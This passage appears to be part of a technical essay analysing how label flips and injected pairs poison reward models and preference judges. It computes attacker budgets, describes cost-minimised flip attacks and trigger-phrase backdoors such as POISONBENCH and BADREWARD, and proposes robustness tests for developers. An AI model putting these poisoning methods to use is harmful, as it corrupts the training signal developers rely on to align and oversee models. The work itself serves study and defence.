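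Their most extreme case also shows how misleading it can be to assume a normal distribution. In a study of microcredit with about 16,500 households, the estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. This was not statistically significant, so its sign was already unreliable. Removing one household made the estimate positive, and removing 15 made it significant, at 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. If the households' influences on the estimate had followed a normal distribution, changing the sign would have taken about thirty removals. It took only one because the profit data have heavy tails. A few preference pairs with unusually large contributions would have the same effect on a reward model.

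For this reason the table has a last column. Broderick and colleagues proved that, whatever the distribution, the surplus from choosing a share α of the data cannot exceed √(α(1 − α)) standard deviations. Putting this limit in place of φ(z) and solving for the share of flips gives

ε > ½ (1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²)).

For any set of contributions with this mean and standard deviation, flipping a smaller share of the labels cannot reverse the verdict. The bound is nearly exact when a few pairs each make a large contribution and all the others make the same small one. In the microcredit study, the corresponding lower bound for removals is 0.6 of a household, so the data were about as fragile as their signal-to-noise ratio allowed.

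The geometry of the embeddings thus sets the share of labels that must be flipped to reverse a verdict, and multiplying that share by the size of the training set gives the number of flips. Better embeddings increase the share because they raise ρ. But developers often use better embeddings to collect fewer labels, which more than cancels the gain. Suppose a developer stops collecting once the average contribution is two standard errors above zero, which takes (2/ρ)² pairs. With ρ = 0.1 that is 400 pairs, and reversing the verdict takes 8 flips. With ρ = 0.2 it is 100 pairs and 5 flips, and with ρ = 0.5 it is 16 pairs and 2 flips. All three models are equally reliable against chance. The model with ρ = 0.5 withstands the largest share of bad labels, but an attacker has to flip the fewest labels to reverse its verdict.

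### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

An injected pair changes the total by its own contribution, once and not twice. If the attacker can write pairs that contribute −M each, reversing the verdict takes the smallest number of pairs above

S/M = n (w · t) / M.

The average now covers more than n pairs, but dividing by a larger number doesn't change its sign. In the ten-pair example, two injected pairs that contribute −6 each would reverse the verdict, and so would one that contributes −11.

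Injection takes more pairs than flipping when the injected pairs are of ordinary size. An injected pair lacks the factor of two, but an attacker can inject the strongest pair repeatedly, whereas one who flips labels soon runs out of pairs with large contributions. With normally distributed contributions and ρ between 0.1 and 1, the two attacks need equal numbers of pairs when each injected pair contributes between 4.4 and 5.1 standard deviations against the verdict. Above that range, injection needs fewer pairs. If the developer rejects feature differences longer than B, M is at most B‖t‖. In the earlier case of a hundred pairs spread over 400 directions, this limit is 20 standard deviations, and three injected pairs could have the same effect as twelve flips.

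Whether real text can come near that limit is an empirical question. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* assumes that, given a prompt and one response, an attacker can find a second response that produces any desired feature difference, at least approximately. Under this assumption, many identical pairs are enough to reach the target, and none are needed if the existing data already lead there. The growth in proportion to the original dataset, mentioned earlier, is an upper bound, so that many pairs are sufficient but may not be necessary. For a centroid model with a limit on length, the formula above shows that they are also necessary, since S grows in proportion to n when the average contribution stays the same. Without that limit, a single injected pair may be enough at any n.

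### Models that keep learning

So far the training set has been fixed, but some developers update a model as new preferences arrive, which gives an attacker many chances to add a little corrupted data. The closest analysis, from computer security, is *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010). It studies programs that average the features of normal web requests and raise an alarm when a new request lies more than a radius r from that average. The attacker can add requests but can't alter old ones, and the program learns only from requests within the radius. The attacker tries to move the average toward a malicious request until the program accepts it.

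Each hostile request can lie at most one radius, r, from the current average. If the program starts with n requests and keeps every one it receives, the i-th hostile request moves the average by about r/(n + i). Kloft and Laskov show that i hostile requests together move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so the number needed grows exponentially with the size of the shift. But a program that keeps everything adapts slowly when honest requests change, so many systems keep only a fixed number n of requests. Every hostile request then moves the average by r/n, and i of them move it by i/n radii. This holds exactly if each new request replaces a copy of the current average, and on average if it replaces a request chosen at random. In simulations where each new request replaced the old one most similar to it, the shift still grew linearly, and it grew faster in higher dimensions.

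A limit on the attacker's share of the incoming data changes the result more than either kind of memory does. Let a fraction ν of new requests be hostile and the rest honest, with a fixed average. The expected shift D, in radii, changes at each step by

(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n.

The hostile requests push the average outward with constant force, while the honest ones pull it back harder the farther it has moved. The two balance at D = ν/(1 − ν), and on average the attacker never gets beyond that point, however long the attack lasts. The numbers below are calculated from these formulas with n = 1,000.

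| Memory | Requests for a shift of 0.18 radii | For 1 radius | For 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 198 | 1,719 | 19,086 |
| Fixed window | 180 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fixed window, limited share | impossible below a share of 15% | impossible below 50% | impossible below 75% |

Unlimited memory offers almost no extra protection against small shifts, and the shifts needed in practice were small. Kloft and Laskov used real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack, and the attacks lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. According to the formula, the attacker would have to control between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. They simulated an attack for which the formula gave 15.2 percent, and it failed with a share of 14 percent and succeeded with 16.

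The formulas also apply to a centroid reward model that averages incoming feature differences and rejects those too far from w. To reverse a verdict, an attacker must move w by (w · t)/‖t‖ against t. With a hundred pairs spread over 400 directions, this distance is B/40. Since w is short, nearly all feature differences lie about B away from it, so the radius has to be about B and the shift is 0.025 radii. Three hostile pairs are enough with either kind of memory, as with a fixed training set. To rule out the reversal on average, the developer would have to keep any one attacker below 2.4 percent of new pairs, a much stricter limit than the web servers needed.

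Even that limit applies only to the average outcome. Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance shrinks as the window grows, and they checked their theory with windows of 1,000 requests or more. For a window of 100 pairs, the bound allows swings with a standard deviation of about 0.07 radii, almost three times the distance that reverses the verdict. The actual swings along one direction may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

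The limit on the attacker's share must also hold for the pairs the model learns from after filtering. As the average moves, some honest data may fall outside the radius and be rejected, which raises the attacker's share of what remains. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule, which stops the updates and restores an earlier safe state when the program rejects too much honest data. With a low threshold for rejections, the limit on the shift stays close to ν/(1 − ν). A reward model's developer could apply the same rule by regularly running a trusted set of preference pairs through the filter and counting how many it rejects.

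## Counting the flips when the model is trained or prompted

Sorting contributions works for a centroid model because each pair's weight doesn't depend on the other labels. In a trained logistic head, flipping one label also changes the weights of the other pairs, and a prompted judge has no contributions to sort. As before, the formulas and worked numbers are original calculations unless a sentence names a source.

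### The logistic head as a weighted centroid

A logistic head with a penalty on large weights minimizes

L(θ) = Σ −log σ(θ · dᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

λθ = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ, with pᵢ = σ(−θ · dᵢ).

The number pᵢ is the probability the fitted model assigns to the opposite of label i. The head therefore adds up the same feature differences as the centroid model, but gives little weight to pairs it confidently ranks correctly and almost full weight to pairs that contradict it.

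A heavy penalty keeps θ close to zero, so every pᵢ is close to one half and θ is approximately nw/(2λ), which points in the centroid direction. If no feature difference is longer than B, then pᵢ differs from one half by at most nB²/(4λ), so λ = 10nB² keeps every pᵢ between 0.475 and 0.525. The centroid model's flip budgets are then close approximations.

With fewer pairs than dimensions, a lightly penalized head can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones. Perfect accuracy on the training pairs is therefore no evidence that the labels are sound. Even a centroid model, given 100 random labels on differences spread over 400 directions, would match about 98 percent of them.

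If the feature differences are all at right angles and equally long, every pair gets the same pᵢ, and the logistic head points the same way as the centroid model at any λ. Flipping a label then reverses only that pair's own term. If only the lengths differ, each pair's influence depends on the penalty. Under a heavy penalty, pair i adds a multiple of dᵢ, so long differences dominate. Under a light one, the fit gives all pairs about the same score gap, and pair i adds a multiple of dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖². If two pairs' differences make the same angle with the test comparison but one is half as long, the shorter one contributes half as much as the other under a heavy penalty and twice as much under a light one. A wrong label on two nearly identical responses therefore does little harm in a centroid model but can do a lot in a lightly penalized head.

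### The penalty and the flip budget

Real feature differences are only roughly at right angles, and the reward model should learn the direction they share. The earlier example with ninety helpfulness pairs and ten safety pairs shows the opposite extreme, where many pairs have exactly the same difference. We again compare two responses, one a full unit safer and a tenth of a unit less helpful than the other.

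| Penalty λ | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Flips that reverse the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.049 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 9.2 | 7.2 | 3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 24.3 | 22.2 | 1 |

At λ = 1,000 the head is nearly the centroid model, and safety has a ninth of the weight of helpfulness. With a lighter penalty, the head fits the helpfulness pairs confidently, so they have much less influence on further fitting and safety gains relative weight. With almost no penalty, the verdict becomes fragile again, because no label contradicts the helpfulness pairs and the helpfulness weight can grow without limit, while a single wrong safety label caps the safety weight at ln 9, or about 2.2.

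All five heads get every held-out comparison in the example right, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose between values of λ but can use the flip budget. A moderate penalty doesn't help against every outcome, though. Making the head prefer less safe responses in general takes six flips at any λ, because five flips leave the ten safety labels evenly split.

### What one flip does to the gradient

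Pair i contributes −σ(−θ · dᵢ)dᵢ to the gradient of the loss. After a flip it contributes σ(θ · dᵢ)dᵢ. The difference is

[σ(θ · dᵢ) + σ(−θ · dᵢ)] dᵢ = dᵢ,

because the two probabilities add up to one. The flip shifts the gradient by the same vector everywhere, whatever the current weights are. Yang and colleagues proved this for DPO with linear features, where the shift also carries the factor β, and recorded the same identity for linear reward models. The shifts of several flips simply add up.

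The shift says how hard a flip pushes, and the curvature of the loss determines how far the weights move in response. Along a direction u of length 1, the curvature is

λ + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(dᵢ · u)².

Each pair that varies along u adds to it. A small change in the weights is enough to balance the push in a direction that many pairs cover, but little besides the penalty resists the push in a direction that few pairs cover. The example shows the size of this effect if we set λ = 1 and add a 101st pair, in which the preferred response is one unit more polite and otherwise the same. One flip gives a push of length 1 in each of the three directions.

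| Direction | Pairs that cover it | Change predicted from the curvature | Actual change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Safety | 10 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

In a centroid model, all three changes would be equal. The prediction is push divided by curvature, which is also the idea behind the influence formula used in auditing. In a few-shot set, almost every direction is like politeness here, in that only one or two pairs and the penalty hold its weight in place.

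The curvature is never less than λ, so flipping a set F of labels moves the weights by at most ‖Σ dᵢ‖/λ, where the sum runs over F. A verdict on a test comparison t is therefore safe from k flips unless

kB‖t‖ > λ(θ · t).

Under a heavy penalty, this becomes the previous section's guarantee from lengths alone. Yang and colleagues give a way to tighten it. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two feature differences. They show that k flips cannot produce a push longer than B√(k + μk(k − 1)), which is much less than kB when the differences point in varied directions. For example, with a hundred pairs spread over 400 directions, an average contribution of B/10 per unit of t, a heavy penalty and μ = 0.2, the bound from lengths rules out a reversal by five flips, and the bound with μ rules out a reversal by nine. If the contributions follow a normal distribution, an actual reversal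 takes about 33 flips, so both guarantees are sound but cautious.

Finding the best flips is NP-hard in general, but that offers little protection with so few comparisons. Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and built a target that seven particular flips would reach. Both of their search methods recovered exactly those seven, one in 0.7 seconds and the other in about a seven-thousandth of a second. When they retrained the assistant on the flipped labels, its behavior was about 19 times as far from the clean version as from the target. The attacker in these tests knew the embeddings, and the targets were reachable by design.

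### When fewer flips can do the same work

Because the shifts add up, two different sets of flips can have the same effect. If d₃ = d₁ + d₂, flipping pair 3 shifts the gradient by the same amount as flipping pairs 1 and 2 and produces an identical fitted head, so an attacker can replace two flips with one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a general method for calculating how few flips an attacker would need to reach a given reward model.

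Let s be the sum of the feature differences that the attacker planned to flip, and let aᵢ be the share of pair i's labels that the attacker flips in the cheaper version. The problem is then to minimize

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ, subject to a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ = s and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables. Its solution can include fractions, which make sense if several annotators label each pair. With one label per pair, the attacker has to round the solution, so the result only approximates the target.

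Kusaka and colleagues also bound the minimum without solving the program. Write the planned flips as a list f of ones and zeros, and let Pf be the list with the smallest sum of squares that produces the same s. P discards the part of the plan that the features can't register. The minimum cost is at least

‖Pf‖² / (the largest entry of Pf, ignoring signs).

For the three pairs above, with d₁ and d₂ independent, f is (1, 1, 0) and Pf is (⅓, ⅓, ⅔). The sum of squares is ⅔ and the largest entry is ⅔, so the bound is 1, which is also the true minimum. The upper bound is the cost of the original plan or of a mixture of f and Pf, whichever is smaller:

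‖(αf + γPf) / (α + γ)‖₁.

Here α is the amount by which Pf would push labels outside the permitted range, γ is the distance between the planned labels and the ends of that range, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. If every pair has one definite label, γ is zero, so whenever Pf would push labels outside the range, the mixture is just the original plan and the upper bound guarantees no reduction in label changes. In the simulations, ‖Pf‖₁ was still usually a good estimate of the total label change needed, at three to four times the lower bound.

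In those simulations, which used random embeddings, the method began to reduce the number of flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. Kusaka and colleagues then tested it on real preference data, starting from an existing attack that flips 5 percent of the labels to make an assistant's answers longer. The ratios in the table are calculated from the dataset and embedding sizes they report.

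| Dataset | Model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original attack | Same, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
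| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | all three | below 1 | none | | |

The reduction in flips grows steadily with the number of pairs per feature, as the theory predicts. The condition on s gives one equation per feature and each pair adds an unknown, so more pairs per feature give the attacker more alternatives to choose from. On HH-RLHF, however, the attack that used fewer flips was also weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30 percent fewer flips but lost half its effect. These experiments trained the whole language model by DPO, so the theory for fixed embeddings applies only approximately.

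With a hundred pairs and 4,096 features, the equations outnumber the unknowns. If the differences are linearly independent, no two sets of flips give the same head, so the original plan is the only solution. Kusaka and colleagues conclude that richer features make a model more robust to label flips. That is right for an attacker who wants one exact reward model, but an attacker who wants to reverse a verdict has to satisfy only a single inequality, which a vast number of models do. Flipping about 2 percent of the labels still reverses a verdict in a centroid model with ρ = 0.1, however many features the embedding has. The last row of the table is therefore not a sign of safety for a developer with few pairs.

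### Injected pairs and the limits of a long difference

An injected pair affects a logistic head less simply than a centroid model, because the head largely stops responding to a pair once it fits it. An injected difference z pulls the weights by σ(−θ · z)z. The part of this pull that makes θ longer is proportional to x/(1 + eˣ), where x = θ · z, and this expression never exceeds 0.2785, however long z is. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* has this constant in the denominator of its sample counts. To hold the head at a target θ†, the injected pairs have to balance the sound pairs and the penalty, which takes

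θ† · ∇L(θ†) / 0.2785

pairs, rounded up, if the expression is positive. The paper proves that this many identical pairs are enough, and the limit on each pair's pull shows that fewer are not.

The gradient ∇L sums over all sound pairs, so for a fixed target the count can grow in proportion to the dataset. The paper's simpler upper bound, for embeddings of length at most 1 and single responses, is

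(λ‖θ†‖² + 2n‖θ†‖) / 0.2785.

With a hundred sound pairs, λ = 1 and a target of length 1, this allows for 722 injected pairs, about seven times the original set. The paper proves lower bounds only for DPO. Apart from rounding, the bound that covers existing data is λ/0.2785 times the squared distance between the target and the starting model (less a tolerance), minus n, so a larger dataset lowers it. With λ = 1, no tolerance and a hundred existing pairs, the bound is negative, and so useless, unless the distance is more than about 5.3. The paper acknowledges this limitation but argues that real attackers often want a model far from the original.

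Reversing a verdict can take much less. Fit the head to the sound pairs under the condition that the two test responses tie, so θ · t = 0, with t scaled to length 1. Let G be the pull of the sound pairs toward the original winner at that point:

G = Σ σ(−θ · dᵢ)(dᵢ · t).

Now add m pairs whose difference is −Mt. At a tie each of them pulls with force M/2, so they reverse the verdict exactly when

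mM/2 > G.

This count is exact for a logistic head at any λ. In the earlier case of a hundred pairs with an average contribution of B/40, G is 1.25B under a heavy penalty. If M can't be longer than B, the attacker needs three pairs, the same number as for the centroid model. Without a limit on length, one pair is always enough.

One long pair cannot reverse the verdict by much. To make the former loser win by a gap of g, the attacker needs at least gG/0.2785 pairs of this kind. Even a tiny reversal matters when the reward model is used to pick the best of several responses, because only their order counts. In reinforcement learning the size of the gap also counts, so the constant gives some protection.

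### Prompted judges and activation-based models

Yang and colleagues show that when a reward model retrains its language model, the shift caused by flipping a label generally depends on the current parameters, so one cannot list the shifts in advance. A prompted judge receives the labelled examples as text, without any training, and nobody has a formula for how one of those labels affects its verdict on another comparison.

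A developer can test the effect of corrupted labels directly by recording the judge's verdicts on the comparisons that matter, flipping one label in the prompt, and running the judge again on the same comparisons. The developer then repeats this for every other label and every pair of labels.

| Labelled examples | Single flips | Double flips | All possible relabelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 255 |
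| 12 | 12 | 66 | 4,095 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | about 1 million |
| 130 | 130 | 8,385 | about 10³⁹ |

Testing all single and double flips of 8 examples takes 36 runs. If none of them changes a verdict, this proves that the flip budget for that verdict is at least three, provided that the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the examples keep their order. Testing all 255 relabelings gives the exact budget for every comparison tested, and is also practical for a developer.

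With 130 examples, testing every double flip alone takes 8,385 runs. A shorter search flips each label singly and then tries all pairs among the ten most damaging, which takes 175 runs. This search can miss a weakness, because two labels that are harmless to flip singly may do damage when flipped together. Using fewer examples may be better. The Activation Reward Model built on Qwen lost only about one percentage point when it used 12 examples instead of 130, and testing all single and double flips of 12 labels takes 78 runs.

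If a judge samples its answers, or if the order of the examples changes, some verdicts will change even when no label has been flipped. The developer should first measure how often this happens, and count a label flip as harmful only if it changes verdicts more often than that. Some systems also draw new examples for every comparison. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* gives code for an eight-example judge that does this on one benchmark, drawing from a pool of 130 examples. One wrong label in that pool would appear in about 6 percent of prompts, so a test on a single fixed prompt would usually miss it.

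In an activation-based model, one wrong label can distort both the averages and the selection of attention heads if the same examples are used for both steps. A developer can separate the two effects by first keeping the selected heads fixed and recomputing only the averages, which takes little compute, and then repeating the whole procedure. The second test takes much more compute because each run includes a 600-step search. Testing all single and double flips of 130 labels would take 5.1 million steps.

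The search is also random, so the developer has to repeat it with uncorrupted labels to see how much the result varies. Overall accuracy is probably too coarse a measure. The Qwen version scored 76.7, 76.0 and 76.9 percent with 20, 40 and 80 examples. Changes of half a point occur without any deliberate corruption, so a flip that reversed one important verdict would not be noticeable in the overall score.

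### How models respond to flipped labels in a prompt

The labels in a prompt don't fully determine a language model's answers, because what it learned in earlier training also affects them. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested this on a task of deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. In one version the correct answers were reversed, so "No" meant that the steps did lead back. Models that only saw examples in the prompt had severe trouble following the reversed labels, and fine-tuned models did much better. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares correct with inverted labels on sentiment and inference tasks. According to its subtitle, small language models cannot flip their labels.

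Other results suggest the opposite. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) swapped answer options such as "hate" and "non-hate", and every model tested learned the swapped task from examples, including models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement, because models with self-attention improved most in that experiment as examples were added. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed sentiment labels in financial news than to adopt a persona. The same paper also predicted how the probability of a flipped answer changes when examples are combined with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state directly. The correlation between its predictions and the measured behavior was 0.96.

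These experiments use classification tasks in which the labels are reversed consistently, so a model can learn the reversal as a rule. Two wrong labels among eight don't form such a rule, and a preference between two long answers is less clear-cut than the sentiment of a sentence. The experiments therefore don't establish how many flipped labels it takes to change a preference judge. They suggest that a prompted judge resists wrong labels when they conflict with the judgments it would make without them. But a judge can also resist correct labels. On the pairs with padded wrong answers, where activation steering had made a large difference, eight correct examples in the prompt barely changed the Qwen judge's accuracy, bringing it to only 8.7 percent. This judge would presumably be hard to corrupt with eight wrong labels, but it also failed to learn the preference expressed by the eight correct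 ones.

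## What poisoning experiments have measured

Several research groups have deliberately corrupted preference data and measured the effect. In one experiment, corrupting 0.3 percent of the labels was enough for the attack to succeed completely, while in another, corrupting 10 to 20 percent did little. Most of the difference comes from who chose the corrupted pairs, what kind of model learned from them, and which outcome counted as harm.

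### Label flips that favor one response

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct tests of label flips on reward models. The attacker can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the items that people compare. A dishonest annotator would be in this position, which Kusaka and colleagues consider arguably the most realistic threat. The attacker wants the reward model to rank one target item above the others (promotion) or below them (demotion). To make the task hard, Wu and colleagues promoted the item that the clean reward model scored lowest and demoted the one it scored highest. They measured success as the share of other items that the target outranked after training or, for demotion, the share that outranked it.

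The experiments tested the attack in four domains: language model answers labeled for harmlessness, Amazon product reviews, short movements of simulated robots, and short stretches of play in Atari games. The table shows the best promotion attack in each domain, with the number of flipped labels calculated from the share of labels flipped.

| Domain | Reward model | Training pairs | Labels flipped | Success |
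|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | LLaMA-7B, retrained | about 30,000 | 0.3% (about 90) | 100% |
| Product reviews | small neural network on fixed embeddings | 4,500 | 1% (45) | 60–70% |
| Product reviews | same network | 4,500 | 5% (225) | 100% |
| Product reviews | linear model on the same embeddings | 4,500 | 10% (450) | 100% |
| Robot "Hopper" | small neural network | 1,250 | 10% (125) | about 90% |
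| Robots "Reacher" and "Walker" | small neural network | 1,250 | 10% (125) | just over 50% |
| Atari games | neural network on images | – | 5% | nearly 50% |

Demotion was somewhat easier for the robots. In Hopper it succeeded almost completely with 1 percent of the labels, or about 12 flips.

Wu and colleagues attribute the safety result, by far the most alarming, to the dataset's limited range of prompts and responses. Many pairs contain the same response or a very similar one, so flipping the labels on those pairs is highly effective. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a reward model can give every distinct response its own score, and that the target response appears in 90 of 30,000 pairs and loses all of them. Flipping those 90 labels, 0.3 percent of the set, makes it win every comparison, and a Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty then ranks it above everything else. If the response appeared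 90 times in 300,000 pairs, the attacker would still need 90 flips, but they would be 0.03 percent of the labels. The 0.3 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to a set of a hundred pairs, where it would be less than one label and where most responses appear only once.

Wu and colleagues also found that the attack affected a language model trained with the poisoned reward model, this time with a randomly chosen target response. Without an attack, the language model chose that response less than 1 percent of the time. With 1, 3 and 5 percent of the labels flipped, it chose it 93, 93.5 and 99 percent of the time. They ran the language-model experiments only once because of the cost, whereas the other results are averages over five runs.

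The product reviews are the most relevant domain for few-shot designs because the language model that computes their embeddings stays fixed. The attack needed twice as many flips to succeed completely against the linear model as against the neural network, and the linear model was only slightly less accurate on test pairs, at 91.5 percent against 92.3. The network fit every training label, while the linear model fit only 92.3 percent of them. A model that can't fit every label probably can't score a single review differently from similar ones as easily. A linear model loses this advantage in a few-shot set, which has fewer pairs than the embedding has dimensions. The review set had 4,500 pairs, far more than the 768 dimensions of a standard embedding of this kind.

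None of these attacks lowered test accuracy much, which fits the invented helpfulness and safety example. Wu and colleagues add that people disagree about preferences anyway, so a developer could easily blame a small drop on that.

In most tests the attacker saw the whole dataset, but success fell only slowly when the attacker saw just part of it. In the robot tasks, knowing the design of the neural network hardly helped. Simple attacks based only on which items resembled the target often did as well as computationally heavy ones, and sometimes better. One annotator could have supplied enough corrupted labels. Wu and colleagues point out that 70 people labeled the full collection of about 330,000 pairs behind the safety dataset, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6 percent. An average annotator labeled 1.4 percent, almost five times the share that the safety attack used. But annotators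 usually can't choose which pairs they receive, so any one of them may get few of the pairs that matter to the attack.

Wu and colleagues also tested four existing defenses. Two search for unusual pairs and remove them. A third trains a model, removes the pairs the model fits worst, and trains again. The fourth, ALIBI, adds random noise to the labels to limit the effect of any single label, then corrects for the noise statistically. In the safety task, one of the searches for unusual pairs was too slow to use, and the other three defenses had little effect, even with only 0.3 percent of the labels flipped. ALIBI did best elsewhere. With 10 percent of the review labels flipped, it reduced the success rate of promotion from 100 percent to about 60 percent and that of demotion to about 40 percent. It also helped in Hopper and Walker, but not in Reacher.

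The other three defenses probably failed because flipped pairs don't look unusual. Flipping a label leaves the texts unchanged, and a model that has learned the flipped labels fits them well, so these pairs don't show unusually large errors either.

### Attacks that change the texts or images

Some attackers can also edit what annotators compare. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks in *POISONBENCH* on 22 openly available language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on preference pairs by DPO, so there was no separate reward model to corrupt. Both attacks are meant to make the model misbehave only when the prompt ends with a short trigger phrase.

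In the first attack, which inserts content, Fu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the preferred responses in 3 percent of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, or about 4,800, to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then measured how much more often a model trained on the altered data mentioned the chosen subject when the trigger was present than a model trained on clean data did.

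The second attack is closer to a plain label flip. It reverses the labels on about 3,100 (5 percent) of the 61,966 pairs in UltraFeedback and adds the trigger to their prompts. To make the flips hard to notice, Fu and colleagues chose pairs in which the two responses were about equally good overall but differed in one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They then used a separate reward model to measure how far that quality dropped when the trigger was present. For scale, two of the models scored about 63 for helpfulness when no harmful trigger was present.

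The next table covers the families with more than one size. Each figure is an average over four subjects or four qualities, in points.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Rise in mentions | Drop in the targeted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78, 54 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31, 33 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
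| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2, 1 | 24, 27 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to poisoning. With inserted content, they were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. With reversed labels, the larger model's score dropped more in all six families, though this may be partly because larger models start with higher scores and have more to lose.

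A low figure in the table isn't good evidence that a model resists poisoning. The same attack on Llama-3-8b raised mentions of Trump by 86 points but mentions of Tesla by only 6. When Fu and colleagues tried other trigger phrases, the increase for Tesla reached as much as 97 points. The damage also depended on which quality the attack targeted. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

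Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01 to 5 percent, and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line with the share. They conclude that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model's behavior dramatically. Their fitted lines suggest something less alarming for very small amounts. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the line is

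log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency and r the share of poisoned pairs. With natural logarithms, poisoning 0.1 percent of the pairs raises the frequency from about 0.06 to 0.07 percent of responses. Poisoning 3 percent multiplies it by 74, to about 4.5 percent. Each added percentage point roughly quadruples the frequency, so most of the effect comes from the last few points.

Changing the training method helped only a little. In a test with Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO lost 30.0 points on average, a variant designed for noisy labels lost 28.6, and IPO, the best alternative, lost 22.7. Methods for noisy labels usually assume that errors are random, but the errors in this test were not random.

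A linear scorer on fixed embeddings limits how a trigger phrase can affect the score. The phrase is part of the prompt, so it changes the embeddings of both responses, and any change common to both cancels in the feature difference d. A retrained network can learn to combine the trigger with other features much more freely.

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed that reward models that score images can be poisoned without any wrong labels. Its reward model resembles a few-shot design in that a pretrained encoder, CLIP, stays fixed and only a small network is trained to score its embeddings of images and prompts. However, the training set had 13,000 pairs, far more than a few-shot set.

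In one version of the attack, the attacker controls the labels, while in the other, the attacker only submits images, which annotators label honestly. The submitted images look ordinary, but small changes move their embeddings close to those of images showing something else, such as eyeglasses. An annotator who prefers one of the altered images therefore teaches the reward model to prefer eyeglasses.

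Duan and colleagues then used the poisoned reward model to train an image generator, and counted how often it drew eyeglasses when the prompt mentioned an old person. The clean generator drew them in 11 percent of images. With 3 percent of pairs poisoned, the share rose to between 92 and 100 percent when the attacker controlled the labels, and to between 73 and 83 percent when the pairs were labeled honestly. Each range covers three generators used to produce the attack images.

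Asking more people to label these pairs would not help, because they would see the same ordinary images and agree. A developer would have to notice that the embedding doesn't match the picture. Duan and colleagues suggest such checks but don't test any.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about text. The attacker supposedly doesn't know the reward model, but the attack images collide with their targets in CLIP's embedding space, which the reward model also uses. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work against a different encoder. Text is also harder to adjust than an image, because an attacker can't change a word by an invisible amount, as they can a pixel.

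### Corruption in a difference of means

None of the reward models above was a centroid model, so the closest test of the centroid calculation comes from research on steering, which changes a language model's behavior while it runs. A developer collects responses that show some behavior and responses that don't, averages the model's internal activations for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first, as in w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Adding this steering vector to the model's activations makes the behavior more likely.

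Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, computed steering vectors from 800 pairs and tested them on 200 questions. They used three models with three to seven billion parameters and six behaviors, including power seeking, wealth seeking and resistance to correction. They measured how strongly the steered model favored the answer that showed the behavior over the one that didn't, which is not a measure of a reward model's accuracy.

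The experiments corrupted up to 40 percent of the pairs in three ways, and each test was run three times. The pairs were chosen at random, with no attempt to find the most damaging ones.

| Corruption | What happens to a pair | Effect on the vector | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | sentences of random characters replace both responses | shorter, almost the same direction | small, even at 40% |
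| Mislabeling | the two responses trade places | much shorter, almost the same direction | marked beyond about 20% |
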